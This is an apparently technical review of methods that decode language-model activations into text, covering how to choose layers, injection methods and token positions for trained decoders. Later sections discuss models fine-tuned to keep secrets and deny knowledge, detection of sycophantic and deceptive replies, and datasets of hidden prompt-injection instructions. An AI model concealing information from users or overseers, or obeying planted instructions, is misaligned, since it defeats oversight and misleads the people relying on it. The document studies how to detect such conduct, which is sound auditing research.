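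SelfIE includes a check on which words of a generated description come from the vector. A model that reads "Mount Everest" from a vector may well continue "is a popular tourist attraction" out of habit. Chen and colleagues score each output token $t_k$ by how much the inserted vector $v$ raises its probability, given the prompt $q$ and the tokens already written:

$$\text{score}_k = p(t_k \mid q, t_{<k}, v) - p(t_k \mid q, t_{<k})$$

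A token with a score near zero was predictable from the earlier words alone. The score is worth computing whenever a sweep uses free-text descriptions, because without it a long, mostly invented description can get credit for matching a reference.

These sweeps date from 2023 and 2024 and cover older models. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) studied five newer ones, from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B, and looked for concepts that the model needs but never writes. In their example, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated step is "black hole". A lens that ranks single tokens can show "black" but can't distinguish a black hole from black coffee.

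Concept Lens takes promising first tokens from an existing lens and has the model complete each into a phrase. It then derives a vector for each phrase and ranks the phrases by how well they match the captured activation. Over 2,400 prompts per model, the right concept was among the top ten for 36.6% of prompts with one underlying lens and 54.5% with another. The figure was 21.7% for an earlier method that relies on a fixed list of concepts.

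Gong and colleagues searched a band of middle layers, fixed for each model before the test, and counted a success at any layer in the band. Their scores therefore support looking for unstated concepts in the middle layers, but don't identify the best layer. Some of the success may come from the text, because the original prompt is in the model's context while it completes the phrases. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the model produced the full concept 89.9% of the time. However, the ranking stage compares each phrase with the activation, which limits the success of guesses based on the text.

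### Whether the best layer depends on the question

The depth at which information is readable seems to depend on the kind of information. Vicuna 13B had assembled the name of a well-known person by about 15% depth. In GPT-J, attributes were easiest to extract by patching from the early and middle layers. In LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, accuracy on object states increased with depth.

These experiments used different models and different readers, so part of the variation may be unrelated to the questions. The attribute experiment allows a fairer comparison because its tasks share one model and one procedure. In that experiment, the choice of layer mattered more for some questions than for others. The standard deviation of the patch's accuracy across layers was about 5 points for a star's constellation, 14 for a company's chief executive and 19 for the inside colour of a fruit. A layer chosen using constellation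 questions could therefore work poorly for fruit questions.

None of these sweeps tests grammar, the truth of a statement, sentiment or persona, which are common subjects in datasets for decoders. That information may be readable at different layers and positions than an entity's attributes. Persona questions in particular usually rely on tokens well after the one that named the persona, a much longer distance than any within a name. If a dataset mixes several kinds of question, the builder should sweep each kind separately before averaging the results.

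### Why an untrained reader can miss an answer

The most basic problem is that a vector from one layer can be unlike the vectors another layer normally receives. Belrose and colleagues measured how much each activation dimension varies, and which dimensions vary together, at each layer of Pythia 12B. The further apart two layers were, the less these statistics matched. Two dimensions with extremely large variance also appeared at layer 4 and dominated the layers after it.

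A tuned lens trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with little penalty, but the penalty grew as the layers' statistics diverged (the rank correlation between penalty and similarity was −0.78). A layer-30 vector inserted at layer 3 may therefore contain the answer in a form that layers 4 and 5 do not normally receive.

Chen and colleagues are more optimistic. They hypothesise that the shared residual stream gives all layers a common representation, so a vector taken from one layer can still be readable when inserted at another. Their results partly support this. Vectors from a wide range of layers were readable when inserted at layer 3, but accuracy was generally higher when the write layer was below layer 20 of 80. They suggest that later insertion leaves too few layers for the information to reach the token where the answer begins.

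An untrained patch therefore involves a compromise. Writing a vector back into its own layer keeps it in a familiar form but lets the placeholder contaminate the output, while writing it into an early layer reduces the contamination but makes the form less familiar. Trying several write layers for each read layer shows how much of a profile depends on this choice, provided the builder doesn't use the same examples to pick the write layer and compute the final score.

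Some low scores come from failures to follow instructions. In the game experiment, the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2-Chat scored lower than the 70B version, but 27% of the 7B model's responses and 18% of the 13B model's named neither of the two options, compared with 4% for the 70B model. With those responses removed, all three models had similar accuracy. Counting malformed answers separately takes almost no effort and would keep a builder from concluding that small models don't track the state of objects.

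A stronger reader can also get more from the same vectors. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched Vicuna 7B's vectors into Vicuna 13B through a trained mapping, the entity descriptions were generally better than Vicuna 7B's own. Concept Lens's results depend even more on the reader. When the right concept was added to the candidate list by hand, it ranked in the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the underlying lens. When the method had to find the concept itself, the range was 23% to 62%. The activations were the same in both cases, so most of the misses came from the search for candidates.

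An untrained model can also fail to use readable information in a vector because the words of its prompt suggest something else. Gong and colleagues cite 2026 work on Patchscopes in which familiar word associations overrode the information in the patched activation. Training the model to read activations is the natural remedy for many of these problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes LatentQA as a fix for the mismatch between patched vectors and the inputs a model normally receives.

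### What a probe's success proves

A probe learns its own way of reading each layer, so the vector doesn't need to be in a form that a later layer can process. This makes the probe good at detecting information, but it can also succeed on information the target model never uses. For example, if formal prompts in a dataset tend to be long, a probe for formality could score well by reading length. The pilot should include control tasks, which help estimate how much a probe has learned by itself.

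Belrose and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training the tuned lens to match the model's own final prediction rather than an outside label, so the training does little to reward extracting anything else. They also tested the lens by removing the directions in activation space that it depended on most. Those directions also tended to have a disproportionately large effect on the model's output. Gong and colleagues ran a different causal test, in which they replaced one concept's vector with another's. The model's answers shifted towards those that fit the new concept.

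In an activation dataset, whether the target model needs to use the information depends on the question. "Which persona does the prompt name?" is a fair question at any position where some reader can recover the persona, even if the model doesn't use it. An answer to "How is the assistant about to speak?" is a prediction about what the model will do. A probe that detects the word "pirate" at a later position can't support that prediction without an intervention, or at least a comparison with the model's actual replies.

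### Three readers on the same two questions

Pan and colleagues compared their decoder with a linear probe and an untrained patch on entity facts. They ran the decoder and the patch on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and averaged over the first 15 of its 32 layers. For the linear probe, they reused the earlier figures for GPT-J, which average over all layers. The table also includes the patch's original score on GPT-J.

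| Fact | Linear probe, GPT-J | Patch, GPT-J | Patch, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Trained decoder, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% | 24.3% | 86.9% |
| Athlete's position | 75.9% | 72.2% | 51% | 65.2% |

Only comparisons within one model are close to fair. On Llama, the decoder named the right currency more than three times as often as patching did. Differences in world knowledge don't easily explain the gap, because the decoder is a fine-tuned copy of the model that read the patched activations, and both had learned which country uses which currency. Fine-tuning seems to have made the difference by teaching the decoder to read inserted vectors and answer in the expected form.

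A builder who relied on the patch would have concluded that about three-quarters of the currency questions had no recoverable answer in those layers. Deleting those questions would have removed mostly good training examples.

For an athlete's position, the probe scores highest in the table, though it was tested on a different model. Sports have a limited number of positions and many athletes play each one, so the same labels recur in the probe's training data. Currencies repeat much less. It is therefore reasonable to try a probe first for questions with a few common answers, such as sentiment or refusal, and a patch first for questions whose answers are mostly unique, such as names.

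## Choosing the layer for a trained decoder

Testing another layer by patching requires only more forward passes, but testing it properly with a trained decoder usually requires another training run. Published sweeps therefore compare few layers, usually on a single target model.

### LatentQA's grid of read and write layers

Pan and colleagues trained a decoder for each of 25 combinations of read layer and write layer, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as both target and decoder. They measured each decoder's loss on a test set built from 500 instructions that were not in the training data.

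| Read layer | Write layer 0 | Write layer 7 | Write layer 15 | Write layer 22 | Write layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.165 | 1.277 | 1.374 | 1.435 | 1.564 |
| 7 | 1.114 | 1.024 | 1.119 | 1.222 | 1.311 |
| 15 | **1.013** | 1.017 | 1.076 | 1.171 | 1.269 |
| 22 | 1.039 | 1.049 | 1.102 | 1.168 | 1.268 |
| 30 | 1.067 | 1.084 | 1.129 | 1.176 | 1.261 |

The best combination was read layer 15 with write layer 0. Pan and colleagues attribute this to middle layers having the richest representations of meaning, and to writing at layer 0 giving the decoder the most layers to process the vector. Most of the grid fits this explanation. With write layer 0, the score improves up to read layer 15 and then slowly gets worse. With read layer 15, the score gets worse with every later write layer, by 0.256 in total, which is more than the change across read layers at write layer 0 (0.152).

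The paper calls these scores "test loss" in the text and "perplexity" in the table's caption. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the ranking is the same either way, but the sizes of the differences change. A perplexity of 1.013 would mean that the decoder gave each token of the written answers an average probability (geometric mean) of almost 99%, which is implausible for free-form text. If the scores are losses, that average is about 36% for read layer 15, 35% for layer 22 and 31% for layer 0, all with write layer 0.

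These differences look small partly because many answer tokens are easy to guess. One answer in the dataset is "The assistant crafts responses that briefly highlight a sense of self-assured victory." A decoder can learn to begin with "The assistant crafts responses that" without using the activations. Only the last few words depend on the target model's input, but the loss averages over the whole sentence.

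Read layer 7 doesn't fit the explanation. With write layer 0 it scores 1.114, worse than layer 30. With write layer 7 it scores 1.024, better than layers 22 and 30 achieve with any write layer. A builder who fixed the write layer at 0 and then swept the read layers would have discarded a layer nearly as good as the best one. The cause is unclear, since a decoder that can adapt to layer-30 vectors at write layer 0 should also be able to adapt to layer-7 vectors. The training run may have gone badly, but we can't check this because the grid gives only one score per combination and has no error bars.

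In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), the loss of a similar decoder had a standard deviation of 0.0012 over five training runs. If LatentQA's runs vary as little, the 0.026 difference between read layers 15 and 22 is real, and even the 0.004 difference between write layers 0 and 7 might be. But those five runs each used 500,000 question-answer pairs, while LatentQA has fewer than 17,000 examples, so its runs may well vary more. Retraining also doesn't measure the uncertainty from having only 500 test instructions. Pan and colleagues report the lowest test loss for each combination, which makes all the scores slightly optimistic.

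The read layers are seven or eight layers apart in a 32-layer model, so the best layer could be anywhere from 8 to 21. A parabola through the scores for layers 7, 15 and 22 has its minimum near layer 17 with write layer 0, but near layer 12 with write layer 7. The test set combines questions about personas, goals and facts given in the prompt, and each kind could have a different best layer.

The same layer number can correspond to very different depths in different models. Pan and colleagues report using read layer 15 and write layer 0 in all their experiments, which included Llama models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Layer 15 is at 47% depth in the 8-billion-parameter model, but it is the last of 16 layers in the 1-billion-parameter model and at 19% depth in the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers. If they didn't rescale the layer number, the smallest model's poor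 results on hidden personas may partly reflect a bad read layer rather than the model's size.

A decoder trained on one layer can often read others. Pan and colleagues trained their decoder only on layer 15, but its accuracy on currencies was high when averaged over the first 15 layers. They also used the decoder to steer the target model, adjusting the model until the decoder's answer matched a desired one. Steering worked better when the decoder read layers 0 to 15 in turn than when it read only layer 15.

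### Training one decoder on several depths

Karvonen and colleagues trained their decoder on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% depth, which are layers 9, 18 and 27 in Qwen3-8B. Each depth supplies a third of the training examples. Each example has vectors from only one layer, and the decoder's prompt states which.

On yes/no classification of short texts, accuracy was similar at all three depths and also high at 33% and 66%, which the decoder was not trained on. It was much lower at 0% and 10%. Karvonen and colleagues give two likely reasons, which their experiment can't separate: early layers contain less of the relevant information, and they were outside the decoder's training data.

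LatentQA tested each decoder in its grid on the same layer it was trained on. Read layer 0 still had the highest loss at every write layer, so unfamiliar input can't fully explain the lowest layer's poor results, at least for Llama. Layer 7, at 22% depth, did much better. Neither experiment trained a decoder at around 10% depth, so it is unclear how early a usable read layer can be.

The choice of layer mattered more in three secret-keeping tests, which use models fine-tuned to hide something:

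- In Taboo, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT gives hints about a secret word without ever writing it.
- In User Gender, versions of the same model tailor their replies to a user of one gender but deny knowing the user's gender.
- In Secret Side Constraint, a version of Llama-3.3-70B follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it.

The decoder did better with activations from 50% depth than from 75% on all three tests. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the layer may matter more when a test differs a lot from the training data. They don't test another possible reason, which is that the decoder trained only on activations from the original models. Fine-tuning changes the target's layers, and a vector from 75% depth has passed through more changed layers than one from 50%, so it may differ more from the vectors the decoder trained on. The comparison includes only two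 depths, so it can't show that 50% is the best one.

Training on several depths lets users try different layers later without retraining, but it can also add bad examples. If an answer only becomes readable at 40% depth, the examples captured at 25%, a third of the total, train the decoder to guess. Including the layer number in the prompt may limit the damage, because the decoder can learn to guess at layer 9 while still reading the answer from activations at layer 18. Karvonen and colleagues' version for Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on a single middle layer, but it also differed in its injection method, prompt format and training data, so it can't be used to measure the harm from mixing depths.

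### Where to insert the vector, and how strongly

The write layer and the injection method also affect how well a decoder can read a given layer. Karvonen and colleagues first replaced activations directly, as LatentQA does, but activation norms (vector lengths) grew 20-fold during training with write layer 0 and 100,000-fold with write layer 1. They therefore switched to adding a rescaled copy of the captured vector, which discards its original length.

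Rescaling discards the vectors' length, which helps in a layer sweep. Residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth, as each layer adds to the running total. Without rescaling, changing the read layer also changes the size of the inserted vector, so either could cause a difference in scores. LatentQA's grid may have this problem, since its decoder receives the vectors by direct replacement.

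Bauer and colleagues found that adding the rescaled vector at twice the usual strength helped slightly overall, and helped more on their hallucination score, which rose from 79% to 85% (higher is better). If the captured vector is at right angles to the one already at the placeholder, doubling the strength raises its share of the sum's squared length from half to 80%. They hypothesize that language models normally give tokens roughly equal weight and rarely have to base a whole explanation on one of them. A larger injection may help the decoder give that one token more weight.

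Karvonen and colleagues also compared write layers 0 and 1. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT, training loss did not differ significantly between the two. For Llama-3.3-70B, layer 1 gave about 10% lower training loss, and writing at layer 0 lowered performance by 1% to 11% across three downstream tests. LatentQA's grid skips from write layer 0 to 7, so it couldn't have shown this difference. Karvonen and colleagues chose layer 1 for all their open models, though the choice may not matter for the two smaller ones.

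They had expected layer 1 to work better because the representation changes a lot between layers 0 and 1. Bauer and colleagues give a similar explanation: vectors at the very start of the model point in quite different directions from those at later layers, and after that the directions change little from one layer to the next. When they replaced the placeholder's embedding on Qwen3-8B, as natural language autoencoders do, every run did much worse than with the rescaled addition, although they didn't test this formally.

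Writing an activation into the bottom of the decoder can still work if something translates it first. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses an adapter, a small trained network that turns each captured activation into several artificial token embeddings, which are inserted before the decoder's first layer. The adapter first learns to reconstruct the input text from the activation while the decoder is frozen, and then both are trained to answer questions. With Qwen3-4B as both target and decoder, the answers scored 0.344 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the reference answer. LatentQA's decoder scored 0.327 and an activation oracle 0.234. Nearly all of the oracle's deficit came from fact retrieval and summaries rather than classification. The adapter's success is a reason to choose the write layer and injection method together.

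Each target layer gets its own adapter, so a sweep with this method avoids testing a decoder on layers it has never trained on, but it needs new training for every layer. Storing the activations in advance and using a smaller decoder can reduce the training compute. For a 12-billion-parameter target model, a 4-billion-parameter decoder reduced the two training stages from 33.6 to 14.3 GPU-hours per pass through the data, with a difference of 0.059 in validation loss. The smaller decoder would be a good choice for a sweep if it ranked the layers in the same order as the large one.

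### AObench and the case for a later layer

Bauer and colleagues built a broader set of tests, AObench, to measure what a good activation oracle should be able to do. Its eleven tests cover several kinds of question:

| What the test measures | Tests |
|---|---|
| Predicting the target's next steps | whether it is about to revise its reasoning; which multiple-choice answer it would give if interrupted |
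| Finding something unstated or hidden | a secret word; the system prompt in use; a flattering rather than honest reply; a gap in the information that the target hasn't noticed |
| Extracting specific content | the numbers in an arithmetic problem |
| Quality of free-form answers | vagueness; invented details; naming the wrong subject area |
| Dependence on the activations | whether the answer changes when the same tokens follow different earlier text |

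The last test is designed to detect text inversion. The decoder receives activations from identical tokens in different contexts, so a decoder that only recovers those tokens would give the same answer each time.

Bauer and colleagues suspected that a layer later than 18 might work better on Qwen3-8B, because they believed most features (the concepts a model represents) are found between about 55% and 80% depth. In their sweep, performance peaked at layer 22, at about 62% depth, where the chance-adjusted AObench score was 0.025 higher than at layer 18. They trained each setup on the same number of tokens with three random seeds, which makes this sweep better controlled than LatentQA's grid, though three runs per setup are few for detecting such a small difference.

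Replacing LatentQA's questions with new ones raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, more than twice the gain from changing the layer. All the changes together, including on-policy data (text generated by the target model itself), brought it to 0.435. Based on these numbers, someone with a limited budget should fix poor questions before running a fine-grained layer sweep.

### Supplying several layers at once

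A builder can also avoid choosing one layer by giving the decoder vectors from several. Bauer and colleagues supplied five adjacent layers, 21 to 25, and report a gain of 0.05 on AObench. The baseline seems to be layer 18, and if so, moving from there to layer 22 accounts for half the gain. The largest improvements were on tests about what fine-tuning had changed in a model. Using five layers makes the prompt longer and slows training, since each position needs five placeholders instead of one. Bauer and colleagues think most of the benefit is available from a single layer at about 65% depth.

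In the abstract of their ICML workshop version, Bauer and colleagues list multi-layer input under "preliminary negative results" and write that it reduced the training loss without substantially improving downstream tests. In the full paper, they list it among the four improvements. The two accounts might describe different runs, or the same modest gain with a different emphasis. Even in the full paper, they call the overall improvement in capability marginal, so the five-layer result is a weak reason to make a dataset five times larger.

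Preliminary experiments on Qwen3-4B showed larger gains on seven yes/no classification tasks not used in training. Decoders that read activations from three layers were up to 7 percentage points more accurate than a single-layer activation oracle, and those that read from six layers were up to 11 points more accurate. On tasks used in training, the number of layers made little difference. Some of the gain came from sampling more token positions during training.

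The biggest improvements were in identifying a text's language and telling singular from plural subjects, where accuracy rose from about 60% to between 80% and 90%. A model probably computes these basic properties in its early layers, but the single-layer oracle was tested on activations from the middle of the model. The six-layer decoder may therefore have done better because one of its layers was better suited to these questions, and a decoder trained on a single early layer might have done as well. The experiments didn't include such a decoder, so they didn't test this.

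The vectors from layers 21 to 25 at one position are usually similar, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Supplying all five is therefore much like supplying one vector five times, and any benefit could come from the repetition acting as a stronger injection rather than from information in the other layers. Repeating the layer-22 vector in all five places would test this easily, because the prompt length and the number of injections would stay the same.

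If the capture includes every position from the start of the text, layers 22 to 25 can't add any information to what layer 21 already contains, so any gain must come from making that information easier to use. If the capture includes only a few positions, the higher layers can also add information from positions outside the captured ones.

### Whether the best layer depends on the task, model or metric

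At first sight, the sweeps with trained decoders disagree about the best depth.

| Sweep | Test | Depths compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | loss on LatentQA questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0%, 22%, 47%, 69%, 94% | best at 47% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | yes/no classification | 0%, 10%, 25%, 33%, 50%, 66%, 75% | similar from 25% to 75% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | secret-keeping, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.3-70B | 50%, 75% | better at 50% |
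| Bauer and colleagues | AObench, Qwen3-8B | a sweep including 50% and 62% | best at 62% |

These results could all be consistent with one broad optimum between about 50% and 65%. A peak near 60% would explain why 62% beat 50% on AObench, and would still allow 50% to beat 75% on the secret-keeping tests. Pan and colleagues tested nothing between 47% and 69%, so their results don't rule out such a peak. A first decoder could reasonably start in this range.

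Some evidence points to differences between tasks. Classification accuracy hardly changed between 25% and 75% depth, while the secret-keeping results got worse from 50% to 75%. The layer therefore seems to matter more for one task than the other, but the best layer could still be the same for both. The gains on language identification suggest more strongly that an earlier layer works best for some questions. An averaged score like AObench's can hide such cases, because a later layer may help on eight tests and hurt on three.

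There is even less evidence about differences between models. No two of these sweeps used the same questions and training data on different target models, so any difference between Llama and Qwen could just as well come from the questions. Bauer and colleagues warn that their recommended depth may vary with the model and the application.

The metric can also change the result. According to the workshop abstract, adding layers lowered the training loss without a substantial downstream gain, so choosing by loss would have favoured the more compute-intensive option. Bauer and colleagues say more generally that a falling loss doesn't always bring better capabilities, especially when the decoder trains on predicting nearby text, because it may just be learning surface statistics. However, loss and downstream performance agreed for Karvonen and colleagues' write layers on Llama-3.3-70B.

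Accuracy can also be misleading for yes/no questions. Bauer and colleagues found that activation oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. But its ROC AUC was 0.83, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen sycophantic reply a higher score for "Yes" than a randomly chosen honest one 83% of the time. The activations contained the information, but the threshold between "Yes" and "No" was wrong.

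Changing the layer could shift that threshold without making the answer more readable. The preliminary multi-layer experiments on Qwen models measured accuracy, so some of their 11-point gain may come from such a shift. Computing ROC AUC for the same outputs would show how much, without further training.

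## Choosing the token positions

One run of the target model produces a vector at every token, so a builder can compare positions within a layer without running that model again. A dataset can also mix several kinds of position, as the datasets for LatentQA and activation oracles do.

### Control, stimulus and completion

LatentQA builds each example from a dialogue with three parts. The control is an instruction for how the assistant should behave, the stimulus is a user message that gives it a chance to behave that way, and the completion is its reply. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the control is "In your next reply, please try to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris." The user then mentions setting ambitious goals, admits some hesitation and asks for thoughts. The assistant tells the user to aim high and boasts that it surpassed its own last goal "without breaking a sweat".

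Pan and colleagues capture activations from this dialogue in three ways, with a different question for each.

| Captured tokens | Question, shortened | Answer, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| the control | How does the assistant craft its responses? | with a brief sense of self-assured victory |
| the stimulus, with the control masked | How will it talk about past difficulties? | with superiority, as if overcoming them were second nature |
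| the stimulus and completion, with the control masked | What would it add to a conversation about realistic expectations? | that others may need them, while its own results are extraordinary |

In the first kind of example, the decoder can take a shortcut by recovering the input words and rephrasing them. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the vectors at "triumphant hubris" still contain traces of those words. Pan and colleagues found in early experiments that decoders often failed to generalise from a naively built dataset, and they introduced masking to block this shortcut. They list masking as one of three design decisions that mattered for generalisation, but don't report its separate effect.

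Masking withholds the control's vectors from the decoder, but the target model still processes the control, so attention can copy information about the instruction into the stimulus's vectors. Deleting the control from the target's input would remove that information. Nothing in the user's hesitant message suggests arrogance, so a decoder that answers the question about past difficulties correctly has either read the information attention copied or guessed. The hidden-persona test suggests that decoders can read such information on Gemma-3 as well as Llama. With the same allowance for wrong guesses, a decoder for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model identified 90% of the easy personas and 80% of the scientists.

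Masking doesn't help if the stimulus itself gives the answer away. Pan and colleagues give an example of this mistake in their instructions to o1-preview, which writes the dialogues. When the goal is to ask a paradoxical question, the user can ask for any interesting thoughts but shouldn't mention an interest in brain teasers. The instructions also call for a turn in which the assistant accepts the control and explains how it will follow it. The mask has to cover that turn too if it is part of the target's input.

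The third kind of example allows another shortcut. The completion contains the boast, so a decoder can recover the boast from the completion's vectors and infer the attitude from it, without any information from the control. The target model also didn't write the boast. Pan and colleagues use completions from o1-preview because it follows controls better than the target does, so the vectors show the target processing another model's boast.

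This also affects captures from the stimulus alone. If the target tends to ignore an instruction, the written answer may be false of the target's reply even though it is true of o1-preview's. A builder who wants questions about what the target will do can sample the target's replies and drop the instructions it doesn't follow.

### Varying the position

A decoder that always receives vectors from the same place may learn to read only that place. If every captured token is a final full stop, for instance, it may fail on a vector from a noun. Karvonen and colleagues found that always capturing at one position, such as the token just before the end-of-sequence marker, led to brittle generalisation. They therefore vary the position at random:

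| Training data | Captured tokens |
|---|---|
| Classification, two-thirds of examples | one token, 1 to 5 places before the end |
| Classification, the other third | a window of 1 to 50 tokens that ends 1 to 5 places before the end |
| System prompts, half of examples | every token of the chosen part, as in LatentQA |
| System prompts, the other half | a window of 1 to 3 tokens that ends 1 to 10 places before the end |

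Karvonen and colleagues give no scores for the fixed position. Their held-out classification tests all use the token just before the end marker, so the results don't show how much varying the position helped. For the Claude Haiku 3.5 version, the single-token classification training used only the final token, and classification accuracy was somewhat low. However, they attribute that to the learning rate, and the training differed in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

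If capture positions vary, some captures can come before the words that determine the answer. In the earlier review that ends in "wonderful", four of the five possible single-token captures come before that word, if it is a single token. One remedy is to append the same neutral words to every text and capture from those, since their vectors can all reflect the whole text. Karvonen and colleagues use a similar but less neutral ending in their gender data. A short biography of Max Landis ends with "This text is about Max Landis", so the captures fall on or near his name.

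### First tokens, punctuation and chat markers

Some positions have unusual vectors whatever the text is about. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on them. An attention head's weights have a fixed total, so even a head with nothing useful to retrieve must attend to some tokens. This excess attention tends to go to the first few tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. The first token's vector also tends to have a few extremely large values, in dimensions that barely depend on the input. Over 98% of vocabulary items develop such values when they come first.

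The first token is a bad capture point for any question about the prompt, even without the spike. Under causal attention, it attends only to itself. Chat templates usually start every prompt with the same marker, and when they do, the first token's vector is identical in every example.

At later sinks the vector may contain some information, but the spike can obscure it. If the spike accounts for 99% of the vector's squared length, everything else is only a tenth as long as the full vector once an activation oracle has rescaled and inserted it. Recording the length of every captured vector takes little effort and makes such positions easy to find.

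Punctuation is harder to judge. Delimiters can have spikes too, but the model may also store a compressed summary of the preceding text there, according to a paper that Torrielli and colleagues cite. By the time the model reaches a full stop, it has also processed the whole sentence. It seems reasonable to include punctuation among the varied positions for questions about a passage, and to score it separately in the pilot.

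The marker that opens the assistant's turn is a good position for capturing information about the coming reply. It comes after the whole user message, and the target model must predict the reply's first words at or just after it. Because the marker is the same in every example, recovering the captured token doesn't help the decoder answer. Karvonen and colleagues got their best results on Taboo from this marker alone, but the full sequence worked better on their other two secret-keeping tests.

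### Early tokens after narrow fine-tuning

The first few tokens become useful when the question is how fine-tuning changed a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts, took the middle layer's vectors at each of the first five positions, and averaged the differences:

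$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_{j,n}^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{j,n}^{\text{original}}\right)$$

They converted each averaged difference into vocabulary tokens with an untrained patch. At the best position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject, depending on the type of model. They also gave these results to an AI agent that could send five prompts to both versions of the model. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results did so in 39% of cases.

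In a sweep over the first 128 positions, later positions generally carried less information about the fine-tuning, but still some. Minder and colleagues think the models overfit. All the fine-tuning texts share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject constantly. Early positions may show it best because they contain little else. The subtraction should cancel much of what the two versions of the model share, including spikes.

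These results don't justify capturing ordinary activations from the first five tokens, because the method needs both versions of the model and averages over thousands of texts. The trace also weakens quickly when the training data is less narrow. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts reduced it significantly, and ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. Karvonen and colleagues used the differences at the first 10 tokens for models whose fine-tuning data was half general chat. Their oracle could still usually name the subject of the fine-tuning, although it had never been trained on differences.

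### Which tokens give relevant explanations

Torrielli and colleagues tested position selection on a much larger scale. A natural language autoencoder generates about 130 tokens for each activation it explains, so explaining every position is impractical when auditing a long conversation. Earlier users read only the last position before the answer, or eight evenly spaced ones. Torrielli and colleagues explained every token in four datasets, 4.7 million in all, to find which positions were worth explaining.

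Two of the datasets, OpenPromptInjection and Tensor Trust, contain attempts to hijack a model with instructions hidden in its input. Liars' Bench contains honest and deceptive replies. The fourth dataset uses Taboo-style secret-word models that the team trained. The target models were Qwen2.5-7B, two Gemma-3 models and Llama-3.3-70B, each read about two-thirds of the way through its layers. Liars' Bench covered only two of these models, so there were 14 combinations of model and dataset. Another language model judged, without seeing the conversation, whether each explanation was about the threat, for example whether it concerned the secret word.

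They then tried to predict these verdicts from 13 signals, all available from one forward pass of the target model.

| Source | What the signals measure |
|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | how improbable the actual token was; how uncertain the prediction was; how much that improbability varies across possible tokens; how far the token changed the prediction |
| Attention | the share on the supplied context; how little goes to the first four tokens; how much the heads in a layer differ; a score that combines the first two |
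| Activation vectors | the vector's relative length; the dominance of its largest value; the share of its length in the spike dimensions; the change from the previous token in the last layer; the same change at the explained layer without the spike dimensions |

They also tested every pair of signals with three weightings, which brought the total to 247 candidates. As a baseline, they trained a simple classifier that uses only a token's place in the sequence, the part of the chat it belongs to and its place within that part.

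No single signal worked well everywhere. The median ROC AUC was 0.584, where 0.5 is chance, and the highest was 0.796. A signal from the activation vector was the best in 11 of the 14 combinations, but whether high or low values marked the better positions often changed with the dataset. Hidden instructions tended to be at tokens where the model was confident about the next token, while explanations naming the secret word were more common where it was uncertain. A builder who reused a signal from another task could therefore select the worst positions.

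The layout baseline beat the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations, with ROC AUCs from 0.649 to 0.943. Pairs of signals did better than single signals on held-out conversations, but the layout baseline still usually beat them. With eight explanations per conversation and Tensor Trust excluded, 49% of the positions chosen by layout gave a relevant explanation, compared with 39% for the selected pairs and 19% for random choice.

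The tests also show that spikes can cause a selector to choose a poor position. In 7 of the 10 combinations outside Tensor Trust, the position that the best signal ranked highest never gave a relevant explanation. In five of these, the signal picked the first token or another spike because of how it is defined. ROC AUC does not reveal this problem because it averages over thousands of positions, so a builder who plans to capture one vector per text should check the top-ranked position directly.

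On OpenPromptInjection, explaining 5% of positions chosen by layout produced at least one relevant explanation in 99.5% as many conversations as explaining every position, compared with 76.1% for random choice. On the secret-word models, the figures were 95.8% for layout and 59.4% for random choice. Both methods reached 100% on Tensor Trust, but 68% to 86% of all explanations there counted as relevant, because the prompts already told the model to protect an access code and obeying that instruction was enough to satisfy the evaluation question. On Liars' Bench, layout reached only 81.3% because the evidence of deception was spread over the conversation.

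The layout classifier needs no forward pass to choose positions, but Torrielli and colleagues trained it on verdicts from the same dataset. Each dataset puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation, and the classifier can learn where that is. Anyone with a different prompt format would have to judge a sample of positions first. The study also used one evaluation model, one layer per target model and fairly short conversations.

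Many of the relevant positions contain the relevant words themselves, which is a further problem for a question-answer dataset. In OpenPromptInjection, tokens inside the hidden instruction gave relevant explanations 13 to 66 times as often as other tokens in the same message. On Liars' Bench with Llama, 67.5% of the relevant explanations came from system messages, often ones that told the model to lie. Capturing activations only at these tokens would favour the same shortcut that LatentQA's masking is meant to block.

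This problem doesn't arise with the secret-word models, because the word almost never appears in the conversation. On prompt text identical for all three words, explanations contained the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The word was often readable before the reply began. For Llama, explanations contained it at 21% of positions in the user message and 15% in the reply. For the larger Gemma model, the figures were 24% and 28%.

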